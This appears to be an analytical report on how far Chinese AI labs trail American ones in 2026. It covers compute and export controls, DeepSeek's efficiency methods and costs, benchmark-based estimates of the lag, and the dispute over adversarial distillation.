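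China still relies heavily on American-designed chips. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, IFP expects them to supply about 65% of the AI computing power China can use in 2027, including rented and smuggled chips. Any gains from China's push for self-sufficiency should come mostly around 2030. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100s that year, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

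Huawei also plans to get around the lithography limit by stacking two layers of circuits, starting with phone chips and reaching the Ascend line in 2030. BIS doesn't control most of the machines that bond the layers. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Nvidia is expected to ship stacked chips in 2028, with denser circuits in each layer.

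## DeepSeek and xAI: what labs achieved with little and with much computing power

China's shortage of good chips holds back its AI only if a lab needs many chips to build a good model. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, made many investors doubt that labs need so many. Its R1 model came close to OpenAI's best on some benchmarks, although DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on just 2,048 H800 chips. xAI, founded by Elon Musk in 2023 and now part of SpaceX, built some of the largest computing clusters in the world, but its models have led the field only briefly.

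### How compute becomes capability

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. They measure its error as the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. As training compute grows, the loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law:

L(C) = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

Here C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to trial runs. L₀ is the error that remains no matter how much compute a developer uses, because nobody can fully predict what people write.

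Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known version in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They separated the effects of a model's parameters (N) and its training tokens (D):

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, since each token requires roughly six operations per parameter. The same researchers found that developers get the most from their compute by increasing parameters and data together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. With that ratio, the formula gives these results:

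| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Typical probability on the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 29 billion | 0.6 trillion | 2.01 | 13.4% |
| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.92 | 14.7% |
| 10^25 | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.85 | 15.7% |
| 10^26 | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 1.80 | 16.5% |

Going from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP cuts the loss by about 0.09. The next tenfold increase cuts it by 0.07, and the one after that by 0.05. These small differences still matter a great deal to users. GPT-4 took an estimated 70 times the training compute of GPT-3, a gap of slightly less than two rows in the table.

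The formula covers only pre-training. In post-training, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and software rewards successful attempts. Researchers have much less experience fitting curves to post-training.

A lab can also improve its algorithms to reach the same loss with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about two years to match the leader's current model without buying more chips.

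### What DeepSeek-V3 and R1 cost

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion of them process any one token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the compute for each stage, priced at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
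| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pre-training DeepSeek V3 took an estimated 3.3×10^24 FLOP, assuming six operations for each parameter used on each token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the leading American open-weight model of 2024, was trained on a similar amount of text (15.6 trillion tokens) but used all 405 billion parameters on every token, so it took about 3.8×10^25 FLOP, more than eleven times as much. Meta also used about eight times as many GPUs, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). DeepSeek reported that V3 outperformed other open-weight models and was comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

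R1 is V3 with further training in reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, on 512 H800s for about 198 hours, then R1 itself on the same chips for about 80 hours. Preparing data took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total of about 147,000 GPU-hours would cost roughly $300,000 at the same rent and adds only 5% to V3's compute.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates R1's total training compute at 4×10^24 FLOP and gives a speculative figure of 4×10^25 for o1, the OpenAI model that R1 imitated. The second figure assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little compute in post-training, so the tenfold ratio could be well off, though few people doubt that R1 used less compute than o1.

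DeepSeek said that the $5.6 million left out its earlier research and its experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It calculated the figure as if it had rented the chips for two months, which leaves out most of the cost of owning a cluster. The figure also excludes salaries. R1's GPU hours leave out earlier tests, which DeepSeek ran on A100s with a 30-billion-parameter model. In early 2025, many press reports compared the cost of one final DeepSeek training run with the entire annual spending of American labs.

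### Why experiments take most of the research compute

One of DeepSeek's tests shows how quickly the compute used for experiments adds up. To check that it could train with 8-bit numbers, DeepSeek trained 8-bit and 16-bit versions of two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each. The larger model was about the size of V2, which has 21 billion active parameters. Training it both ways takes about 2.5×10^23 FLOP, or 8% of the compute used to pre-train V3, so thirteen such tests would use as much as the final run.

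Labs can't test only on tiny models, because a method that works at small scale may fail at large scale. Most ideas fail, and labs test them all year but train a flagship model only occasionally. The Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.AI spent much more on experiments than on final training runs, as OpenAI did in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference.

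If experiments are the bottleneck, a lab with less compute also finds improvements more slowly. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily a lab can substitute researchers for research compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which means that a lab short of chips could compensate by hiring more researchers. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity fell to about zero, which means that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra compute. Four companies are too few to decide between the two results, and the answer matters a lot for how much export controls can slow China.

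### Two of DeepSeek's efficiency methods

**Mixture of experts.** Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In most of V3's layers, DeepSeek replaced the single large feed-forward network with 256 small ones, called experts, plus one shared expert that processes every token. The model gives each expert a score for the current token:

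s_i = sigmoid(u · e_i)

Here u is the list of numbers that represents the token, and e_i is a list learned for expert i. The model picks the eight experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Only nine of the 257 experts therefore process each token, so V3 can store as much as a very large model while calculating about as much as one with 37 billion parameters.

During training, the model may send most tokens to a few experts, leaving the chips that hold the others idle. Earlier developers discouraged this with a penalty that could make the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable bonus to each expert's score that affects only the choice of experts. After every training step, the software lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones.

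The experts are also spread across 64 chips in eight machines, so tokens have to move between chips constantly, and the H800's slow links could have made the method impractical. Chips in the same machine exchange data at about 160 gigabytes per second in practice, but chips in different machines exchange it at only 50. DeepSeek's engineers therefore limited each token to experts in at most four machines. They sent it to each machine once over the slow network, and the receiving chip passed it on over the faster internal links. Communication still took about as long as calculation, so they scheduled two batches together, and the chips calculated for one while data for the other was in transit.

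**Latent attention.** To write the next token, a model compares it with every earlier token in the conversation. For each earlier token it uses a key, which shows how relevant that token is, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. The chip stores these keys and values in a cache to avoid recomputing them each time, and the cache grows with the length of the text.

DeepSeek's model stores a much shorter list of numbers (c) for each token and rebuilds the keys (k) and values (v) from it when needed:

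c = W₁h, k = W₂c, v = W₃c

Here h is the token's full representation, and W₁, W₂ and W₃ are tables of numbers that the model learns in training, so it learns which information it can safely drop. The technique shrinks the cache by up to 93.3%, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). A 60-gigabyte cache, which would fill most of an H800's 80 gigabytes of memory, could shrink to about 4 gigabytes, leaving the chip room to serve many more users at once.

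DeepSeek also did most of V3's calculations with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which in theory doubles a chip's speed. In its tests, this changed the training loss by less than 0.25%. The American export rules don't account for this gain, because a chip's TPP is the same for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers.

The controls may have encouraged this kind of work. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) find in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that Chinese research shifted after October 2022 towards topics such as compressing models and running them efficiently. The timing is consistent with an effect of the controls, but researchers everywhere had growing reasons to study efficient inference. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American labs can use them on their larger clusters.

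### DeepSeek's 2026 models

DeepSeek kept V3's basic design for R1 and all its other models until it released a preview of V4 in April 2026 (The Decoder, *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*). V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion process each token, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that it was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Its pre-training therefore took about 10^25 FLOP, three times as much as V3's but only about half of what GPT-4 is thought to have used three years earlier. The smaller V4-Flash took about 2.5×10^24 FLOP, less than V3.

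V4 takes the idea behind latent attention further by merging the cache entries of neighbouring tokens. About half of its attention layers merge every four tokens into one entry and look up only the most relevant entries. The others merge every 128. For a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per new token and 10% as much cache as DeepSeek's previous model.

DeepSeek's own tests put V4-Pro close to the best American models of the time, as Mint's *DeepSeek is back* reported:

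| Benchmark | V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90.1% | 93.0% | 91.3% | 94.3% |
| Difficult mathematics (Apex Shortlist) | 90.2% | 78.1% | 85.9% | 89.1% |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE Verified) | 80.6% | – | 80.8% | 80.6% |
| Working through a command line (Terminal Bench 2.0) | 67.9% | 75.1% | 65.4% | 68.5% |
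| Factual recall (SimpleQA-Verified) | 57.9% | 45.3% | 46.2% | 75.6% |

Although DeepSeek chose these benchmarks, it estimated that V4-Pro trailed the frontier by three to six months. It also told users that it lacked the compute to serve V4-Pro to more than very few of them, according to Investor.bg's *DeepSeek представя флагманския си AI модел една година след първоначалния пробив*. It expected prices to fall once clusters of Huawei's Ascend 950 arrived in the second half of the year. V4-Pro was already cheap, at $3.48 per million output tokens against $25 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Qu's *China’s DeepSeek Launches Long-Awaited AI Model*, but the low price doesn't help customers whose requests DeepSeek can't handle.

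According to an analyst cited in *China’s AI upstart DeepSeek drops new model* (Liu, 2026), V4 runs on Chinese chips from Huawei and Cambricon, whereas DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia hardware. The speed tests that DeepSeek published for Huawei's chips are for running a model, which is much easier than training one. DeepSeek calculates that the expert layers of V4-Pro need one gigabyte per second of link speed for every 6.1 trillion operations per second, and that faster links bring little benefit. By this formula, an Ascend 950DT needs about 160 gigabytes per second, but its links carry 2,000. Huawei's lead in networking therefore can't make up for slow calculation once the links are fast enough.

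DeepSeek released the finished V4-Pro in August and has since concentrated on the smaller model. An October update to V4.1-Flash gives shorter answers and completes tasks faster, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026). Shorter answers take less compute, which helps DeepSeek because it is short of compute.

### xAI, Meta and Anthropic under the same rules

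All the large American labs could buy or rent as many chips as they could pay for and find. Epoch AI estimates how much compute the five largest had in December 2025:

| Lab | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
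| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because Google and Meta also use AI chips for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. xAI's range is narrow because most of its chips are in two well-studied data centres in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. xAI was the only independent lab that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes as owning most of its compute.

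xAI ranked last on total compute but put an unusual amount of it into single models. Grok 4, which it released in July 2025, took an estimated 5×10^26 FLOP, more than a hundred times as much as R1. On the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Grok 4 scored 73 at launch, ahead of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 70. DeepSeek's updated R1 scored 68. OpenAI took back the lead with GPT-5 about a month later. xAI had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, and the extra compute bought it a few points and a few weeks. Epoch AI also judges that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

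Meta did worse with more computing power. It released two Llama 4 models in April 2025. An experimental version tuned for conversation ranked near the top of a popular chatbot leaderboard, but the released version ranked far lower. Meta held back the largest model, Behemoth. Mark Zuckerberg then reorganised the company's AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs and offered researchers very large pay packages, and the new lab reportedly discussed abandoning Behemoth for a closed model. In May 2026 Epoch AI still described Meta as spending heavily to catch up. By Epoch AI's count, Meta's lab had about as much compute at the end of 2025 as all Chinese companies together, so a lack of chips did not cause Llama 4's problems.

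Anthropic competed for first place with less compute than its main rival, OpenAI. Its cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, largely because companies wanted its models for coding. By May, Epoch AI ranked it with OpenAI at the top for agentic coding, ahead of Google DeepMind. Anthropic spent the money on more compute. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, its spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

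### Can a lab overcome a tenfold deficit?

Epoch AI argues that a lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute probably can't compete at the frontier. It could try to invent better algorithms, but its richer rivals can run more experiments and hire more of the best people. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Most of the big advances, including reasoning models, came from labs with plenty of compute.

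A lab with less compute can also copy a leader's methods, but copying takes time, and the leader can copy too. When DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, an academic team built a similar system within seven months from the few details then public. The team used about half as much compute and scored 80% on a standard test, against AlphaFold 2's 90%. A lab that copies a language model also needs perhaps three months to train its version, and the leader keeps working in the meantime. Epoch AI expects distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs, to help more than copying methods. It thinks distillation shrinks a tenfold gap several-fold but doesn't close it.

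R1 is the best evidence against this argument. It approached o1's performance about four months after OpenAI first previewed that model, with perhaps a tenth of the training compute. At the usual threefold-a-year pace of algorithmic progress, a saving that large would have taken about two years. But DeepSeek was catching up with a finished model, and OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models worked, so DeepSeek knew what to aim for. Epoch AI allows for breakthroughs of this kind as an exception. Efficiency and copying have kept DeepSeek close to the frontier, but fifteen months after R1, it estimated that V4 was still a few months behind.

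A lab also needs more computing power than it takes to train one model. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro but couldn't serve it widely, and a company that can't serve customers earns less money to spend on its next cluster.

Among the American labs, compute predicts which ones compete for the lead better than it predicts their order. The three labs with the most compute at the end of 2025 also had the leading models in 2026. Among these three, Anthropic did as well as OpenAI with about two-thirds of the chips, and OpenAI's and Google's models each beat the other on some tests. Differences of up to twofold in compute seem to matter less than research choices, while a tenfold difference sets a lab back several months and removes much of its ability to serve users. These thresholds are rough because they come from a handful of companies over two years.

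The ranking also partly explains who has the compute, because good models bring in revenue that buys chips. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic had spent on compute in 2025. No American rule limited the deal, so the chips went to a lab that could make better use of them. A data centre in Malaysia would now need an American licence to rent DeepSeek even 1% as many chips.

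## Kimi K3 and distillation: how far Chinese models trail American ones

On July 16, 2026, three months after DeepSeek previewed V4, the Chinese lab Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which appeared to close most of the gap with the leading American models. Moonshot, which has roughly 300 employees, promised to publish the model's weights. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and uses only 16 of its 896 experts at a time, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. Moonshot claimed that design changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning extra compute and data into capability.

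In early results on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers side by side, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages. It also ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for general text while costing 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Artificial Analysis placed it third in the world.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), however, K3 was about five months behind.

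### Two indexes, one model

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a Substack post that scaling01 (2026) wrote within days of K3's launch, places K3 on both indexes. On Artificial Analysis's index, K3 scored between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched 49 and 37 days before K3, so the lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months.

Artificial Analysis chooses its benchmarks and their weights. Tests of agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) and short coding problems made up 58% of the total weight, and K3 is strong at both. scaling01 considers the resulting score a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor guide to general ability.

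Epoch AI doesn't choose weights by hand for the ECI. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able the students are and how hard the questions are at the same time. For each benchmark, the expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, and D and s are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. The slope is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model ten points above the difficulty should score 73% and one ten points below it 27%. Epoch AI's software looks for the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known scores at once. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has a capability of 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

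This method can compare models that haven't taken the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) has the same aim. A high score on an easy benchmark barely raises a model's estimated capability, because most strong models get one, but a poor score on a hard benchmark affects the estimate more. K3 scored poorly on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, where it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

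Epoch AI had not yet published an ECI score for K3, so scaling01 calculated a score of 155.5 from the available results. That puts K3 between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released in February and March 2026, and means it trailed by 4.4 to 5.3 months. The score's 90% range, 153.9 to 158.2, runs from about the level of GPT-5.2 Pro to about the level of GPT-5.5, which was less than three months old. The lag could therefore have been anywhere from three to seven months.

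Moonshot's own comparison was also biased towards K3's strengths. The company published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four of the benchmarks tested vision or agents, and none tested cybersecurity or very long texts. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds that Moonshot ran K3 at maximum effort on every test, which typically took many more tokens than the American models used. He estimates that K3 is at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six.

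### Backward-looking and forward-looking lag

Backward-looking lag is the time since the leader first had a model as good as the follower's best model today. All the K3 figures above are backward-looking. Forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, so it requires a forecast.

The two measures are equal if both sides improve at the same steady rate, but differ if the leader is speeding up. Scaling01 estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on April 7, 2026, had an ECI of about 161. The trend line through the best Chinese models reaches 161 around March 7, 2027, eleven months after that launch. Moonshot's own trend reaches it in late December 2026, which would make the lag a little under nine months. Both forward-looking estimates are well above K3's five months, because Anthropic's scores had been rising by 18 to 25 points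 a year and Moonshot's by about 14.

Forward-looking lag matters more to a government that wants to know when China will have a model with some dangerous ability. Published figures nearly always measure backward-looking lag, because it can be calculated without a forecast.

### What the published gaps measure

Several government bodies and research groups have measured the gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluates Chinese models, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking skills (Clark, *Import AI 465*, 2026). Stanford's AI Index and Bloomberg's research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence, give the gap as a percentage instead of in months. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports the Stanford figure, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) reports the latest one from Bloomberg Intelligence.

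| Measured by | Date of data | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models on the ECI | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models on the ECI | 4 months on average |
| Stanford | March 2026 | Arena users' preferences | 2.7% |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro and American models on nine benchmarks | about 8 months |
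| AISI | published by July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on 70 cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models, unofficial ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | Model performance scores | about 3% |

The five figures in months are all backward-looking, so they are comparable in kind, though they cover different tests and dates. The percentages are on a different scale. Stanford's 2.7% is the gap between Claude Opus 4.6, with 1,503 Arena points, and the leading Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, with 1,464. Arena points work like chess ratings, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a 39-point lead means that users prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The percentage means little because the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would change nobody's preferences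 but would reduce the gap to 1.6%.

Bloomberg Intelligence's series is at least useful for showing change over time. The gap it measures fell from an average of 10–15% over the preceding year to 6% in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, and then to 3% in October. But benchmark scores bunch together as they approach 100%, so the percentage gap can shrink while the lag stays constant.

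CAISI's estimate of eight months is the largest of the 2026 figures, probably because of the tests it ran. Judging by the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4-Pro was about two months behind. CAISI found it close to GPT-5, which was then eight months old. V4-Pro came within a few points of GPT-5.5 on public mathematics tests, but it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, an unpublished test of translating programs between languages, and 46% to 79% on a partly secret set of abstract puzzles. CAISI rated V4-Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260 on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. At those ratings, V4-Pro should solve about 7% of the tasks that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

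CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so it isn't a neutral party. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, while DeepSeek chose which results to publish.

Epoch AI's average lag of four months is the smallest, partly because its test was lenient. It resampled the benchmark data many times and counted an open-weight model as matching an older closed one if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When it required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. Epoch AI also thinks its estimate may understate the gap, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and American labs don't always release their best models. Scaling01 suspected in July that Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back stronger models because of legal uncertainty.

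The gap in hacking ability has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025. K3 itself did badly in a joint British and American assessment on July 23, but CAISI based its overall rating on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the margin of error is wide.

In November the reported gap grew again. On Artificial Analysis's index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, with every other major American lab in between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (2026). Part of the change comes from tests that Artificial Analysis had just added, on which Chinese models do worse, so this result can't be compared directly with K3's third place in July. An Epoch AI comparison of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5, cited in the same article, found a gap of six to seven months. The article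 also includes a prediction that the gap will be up to nine months if American measures against distillation work.

The evidence suggests that Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind American ones during 2026. About six and a half months, the figure 80,000 Hours uses, is a reasonable central estimate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, so a six-month lag now represents about as much progress as an eleven-month lag did then.

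### How many months a compute deficit is worth

If capability depended only on compute, the lag would follow from a short calculation. Suppose the leader has r times the follower's compute, and that effective compute grows g-fold a year on both sides. Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so it rises when a lab buys chips and also when it finds a better method. The follower reaches the leader's present level after t years, where g^t = r. Solving for t and converting to months gives:

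lag = 12 × ln(r) / ln(g)

With a tenfold deficit and fivefold yearly growth, the lag is 12 × 2.303 / 1.609, or about 17 months. With fifteenfold growth it is 12 × 2.303 / 2.708, or about 10 months. Faster growth shortens the lag because the leader was at the follower's level more recently.

Current combined growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency is nearer fifteenfold than fivefold a year. According to Epoch AI figures cited in Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI*, training compute grew 4.4-fold a year between 2010 and 2024, while algorithmic efficiency doubled every 6 to 12 months, or rose twofold to fourfold a year. Multiplying these rates gives growth of 9 to 18 times a year. Using the threefold yearly efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023 gives about 13 times.

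| Leader's compute advantage | Lag at 5-fold growth (months) | Lag at 13-fold growth (months) | Lag at 15-fold growth (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 10.3 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| 7 times | 14.5 | 9.1 | 8.6 |
| 10 times | 17.2 | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| 16 times | 20.7 | 13.0 | 12.3 |

IFP estimated that a sixteenfold American advantage in training compute should put China about 13 months behind on the ECI, and the formula gives the same answer at 13-fold growth. The observed lag is 6.5 months, which corresponds to a fourfold advantage, so Chinese labs are doing as well as if they had four times their actual compute.

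Some of that discrepancy may come from the sixteenfold figure, which compares the top labs. National shares of AI compute give a ratio of about seven and an expected lag of nine months, which would leave only two and a half months to explain. The lab figure is better for frontier models, but rented and smuggled chips make it uncertain.

The formula also assumes that both sides have equally good algorithms and that their compute grows equally fast. If the American buildout outpaces China's, r rises and the lag lengthens. The assumption about algorithms could be wrong in either direction, since a leader can keep its methods secret but a follower can copy many of them. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the compute needed to match an existing frontier model falls up to sixtyfold a year. At that rate, a lab with a sixteenth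 of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model in about eight months without buying more chips. One commenter objects that the estimate depends heavily on models such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Later models could beat those with much less compute even if algorithms hadn't improved sixtyfold.

SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds the same pattern in a different way. One lab pulls ahead with an advance, which rivals then reverse-engineer. The time open-weight developers need to catch up with the first closed model of each generation has halved from one generation to the next. On this view the gap widens and narrows in cycles, so a measurement just after an American release, such as the one in November, will make China look further behind than one just after a Chinese release.

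### Does distillation explain the difference?

Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and a developer can target particular skills by choosing the prompts (CNAS 2026). Many companies distil their own models, often to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about adversarial distillation, in which a developer collects a competitor's outputs without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

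Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on responses from Claude. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, made a similar accusation against Moonshot. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic also reported that Alibaba had exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. It is unclear from the message count how much of that text went into training.

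Reuters found independent evidence of distillation when it reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents. The Straits Times published the review in November as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer said the practice appeals to teams short of compute because they can query an American model once and reuse the answer many times. The documents show how common distillation is in China, but the projects Reuters describes mostly improve smaller models for particular jobs and don't include flagships such as K3.

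IFP estimates that distillation closes roughly half of the gap that compute alone would produce. Because the formula is logarithmic, this is equivalent to giving the Chinese labs four times as many chips, which would cut the compute ratio from sixteen to four. Combined with the 13-month figure, the estimate implies that distillation accounts for the whole difference between the expected and the observed lag. The estimate is probably too high, because published research, reverse engineering or a smaller compute ratio could explain part of that difference.

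Epoch AI's experiments and examples weakly support an effect of about this size. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several smaller Qwen models. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, scored 62% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 72% for R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 34%. Olmo 3, an American open-weight model whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Epoch AI regards that sixfold saving as an upper bound. If the several-fold gain it expects from distillation means three to five times, a sixteenfold deficit would become a lag of five to eight months, which fits what evaluators observe.

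Labs also need little text for distillation. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, thinks people greatly overrate distillation. Developers mostly use distilled data early on, to give a model a first grasp of how to reason. The large gains come later, from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts and another model's answers can even hinder it. DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero that a lab can skip the distilled data, although the result was less polished. Chinese labs could also pay human experts to write out solutions, as American labs do, but Millidge suspects they distil because it is cheaper and faster. Zyphra distils too, so he knows the method first-hand but has some reason to defend it.

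He argues convincingly that Chinese labs would keep making progress, though less efficiently, if they lost access altogether. His argument is less convincing about how much this would hurt them, because a lab short of compute is the least able to use a less efficient method. Qian also describes China's post-training data industry as much less developed than America's, so the human alternative would take time to build.

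K3 doesn't settle how much Chinese models depend on distillation. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that its results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, credited a small and very talented team, strong research and GPUs rented outside China. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude is clearly part of the explanation, but nowhere close to all of it. He also notes that K3's unofficial ECI lies exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. Moonshot reached that score with an unusually large model, so whatever it copied from Claude did not put K3 ahead of the trend.

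Talent alone is unlikely to be the missing explanation. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and Qian cites research finding that, of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique. When American officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July, their counterparts said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific, according to The Straits Times. China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded, including the claim that it trained on restricted chips in third countries. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor in narrowing the gap, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. An American official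 who knew of the Chengdu talks said Washington considers it the main factor. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions over covert, industrial-scale copying.

In October Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and American labs increasingly hide their models' reasoning, the most useful part to copy. Over the next few generations of Chinese models, the lag should grow from about six months towards thirteen if IFP is right, but barely change if Millidge is. These measures are an imperfect test of the two views, because the November rule on rented chips took effect at almost the same time and could also lengthen the lag.

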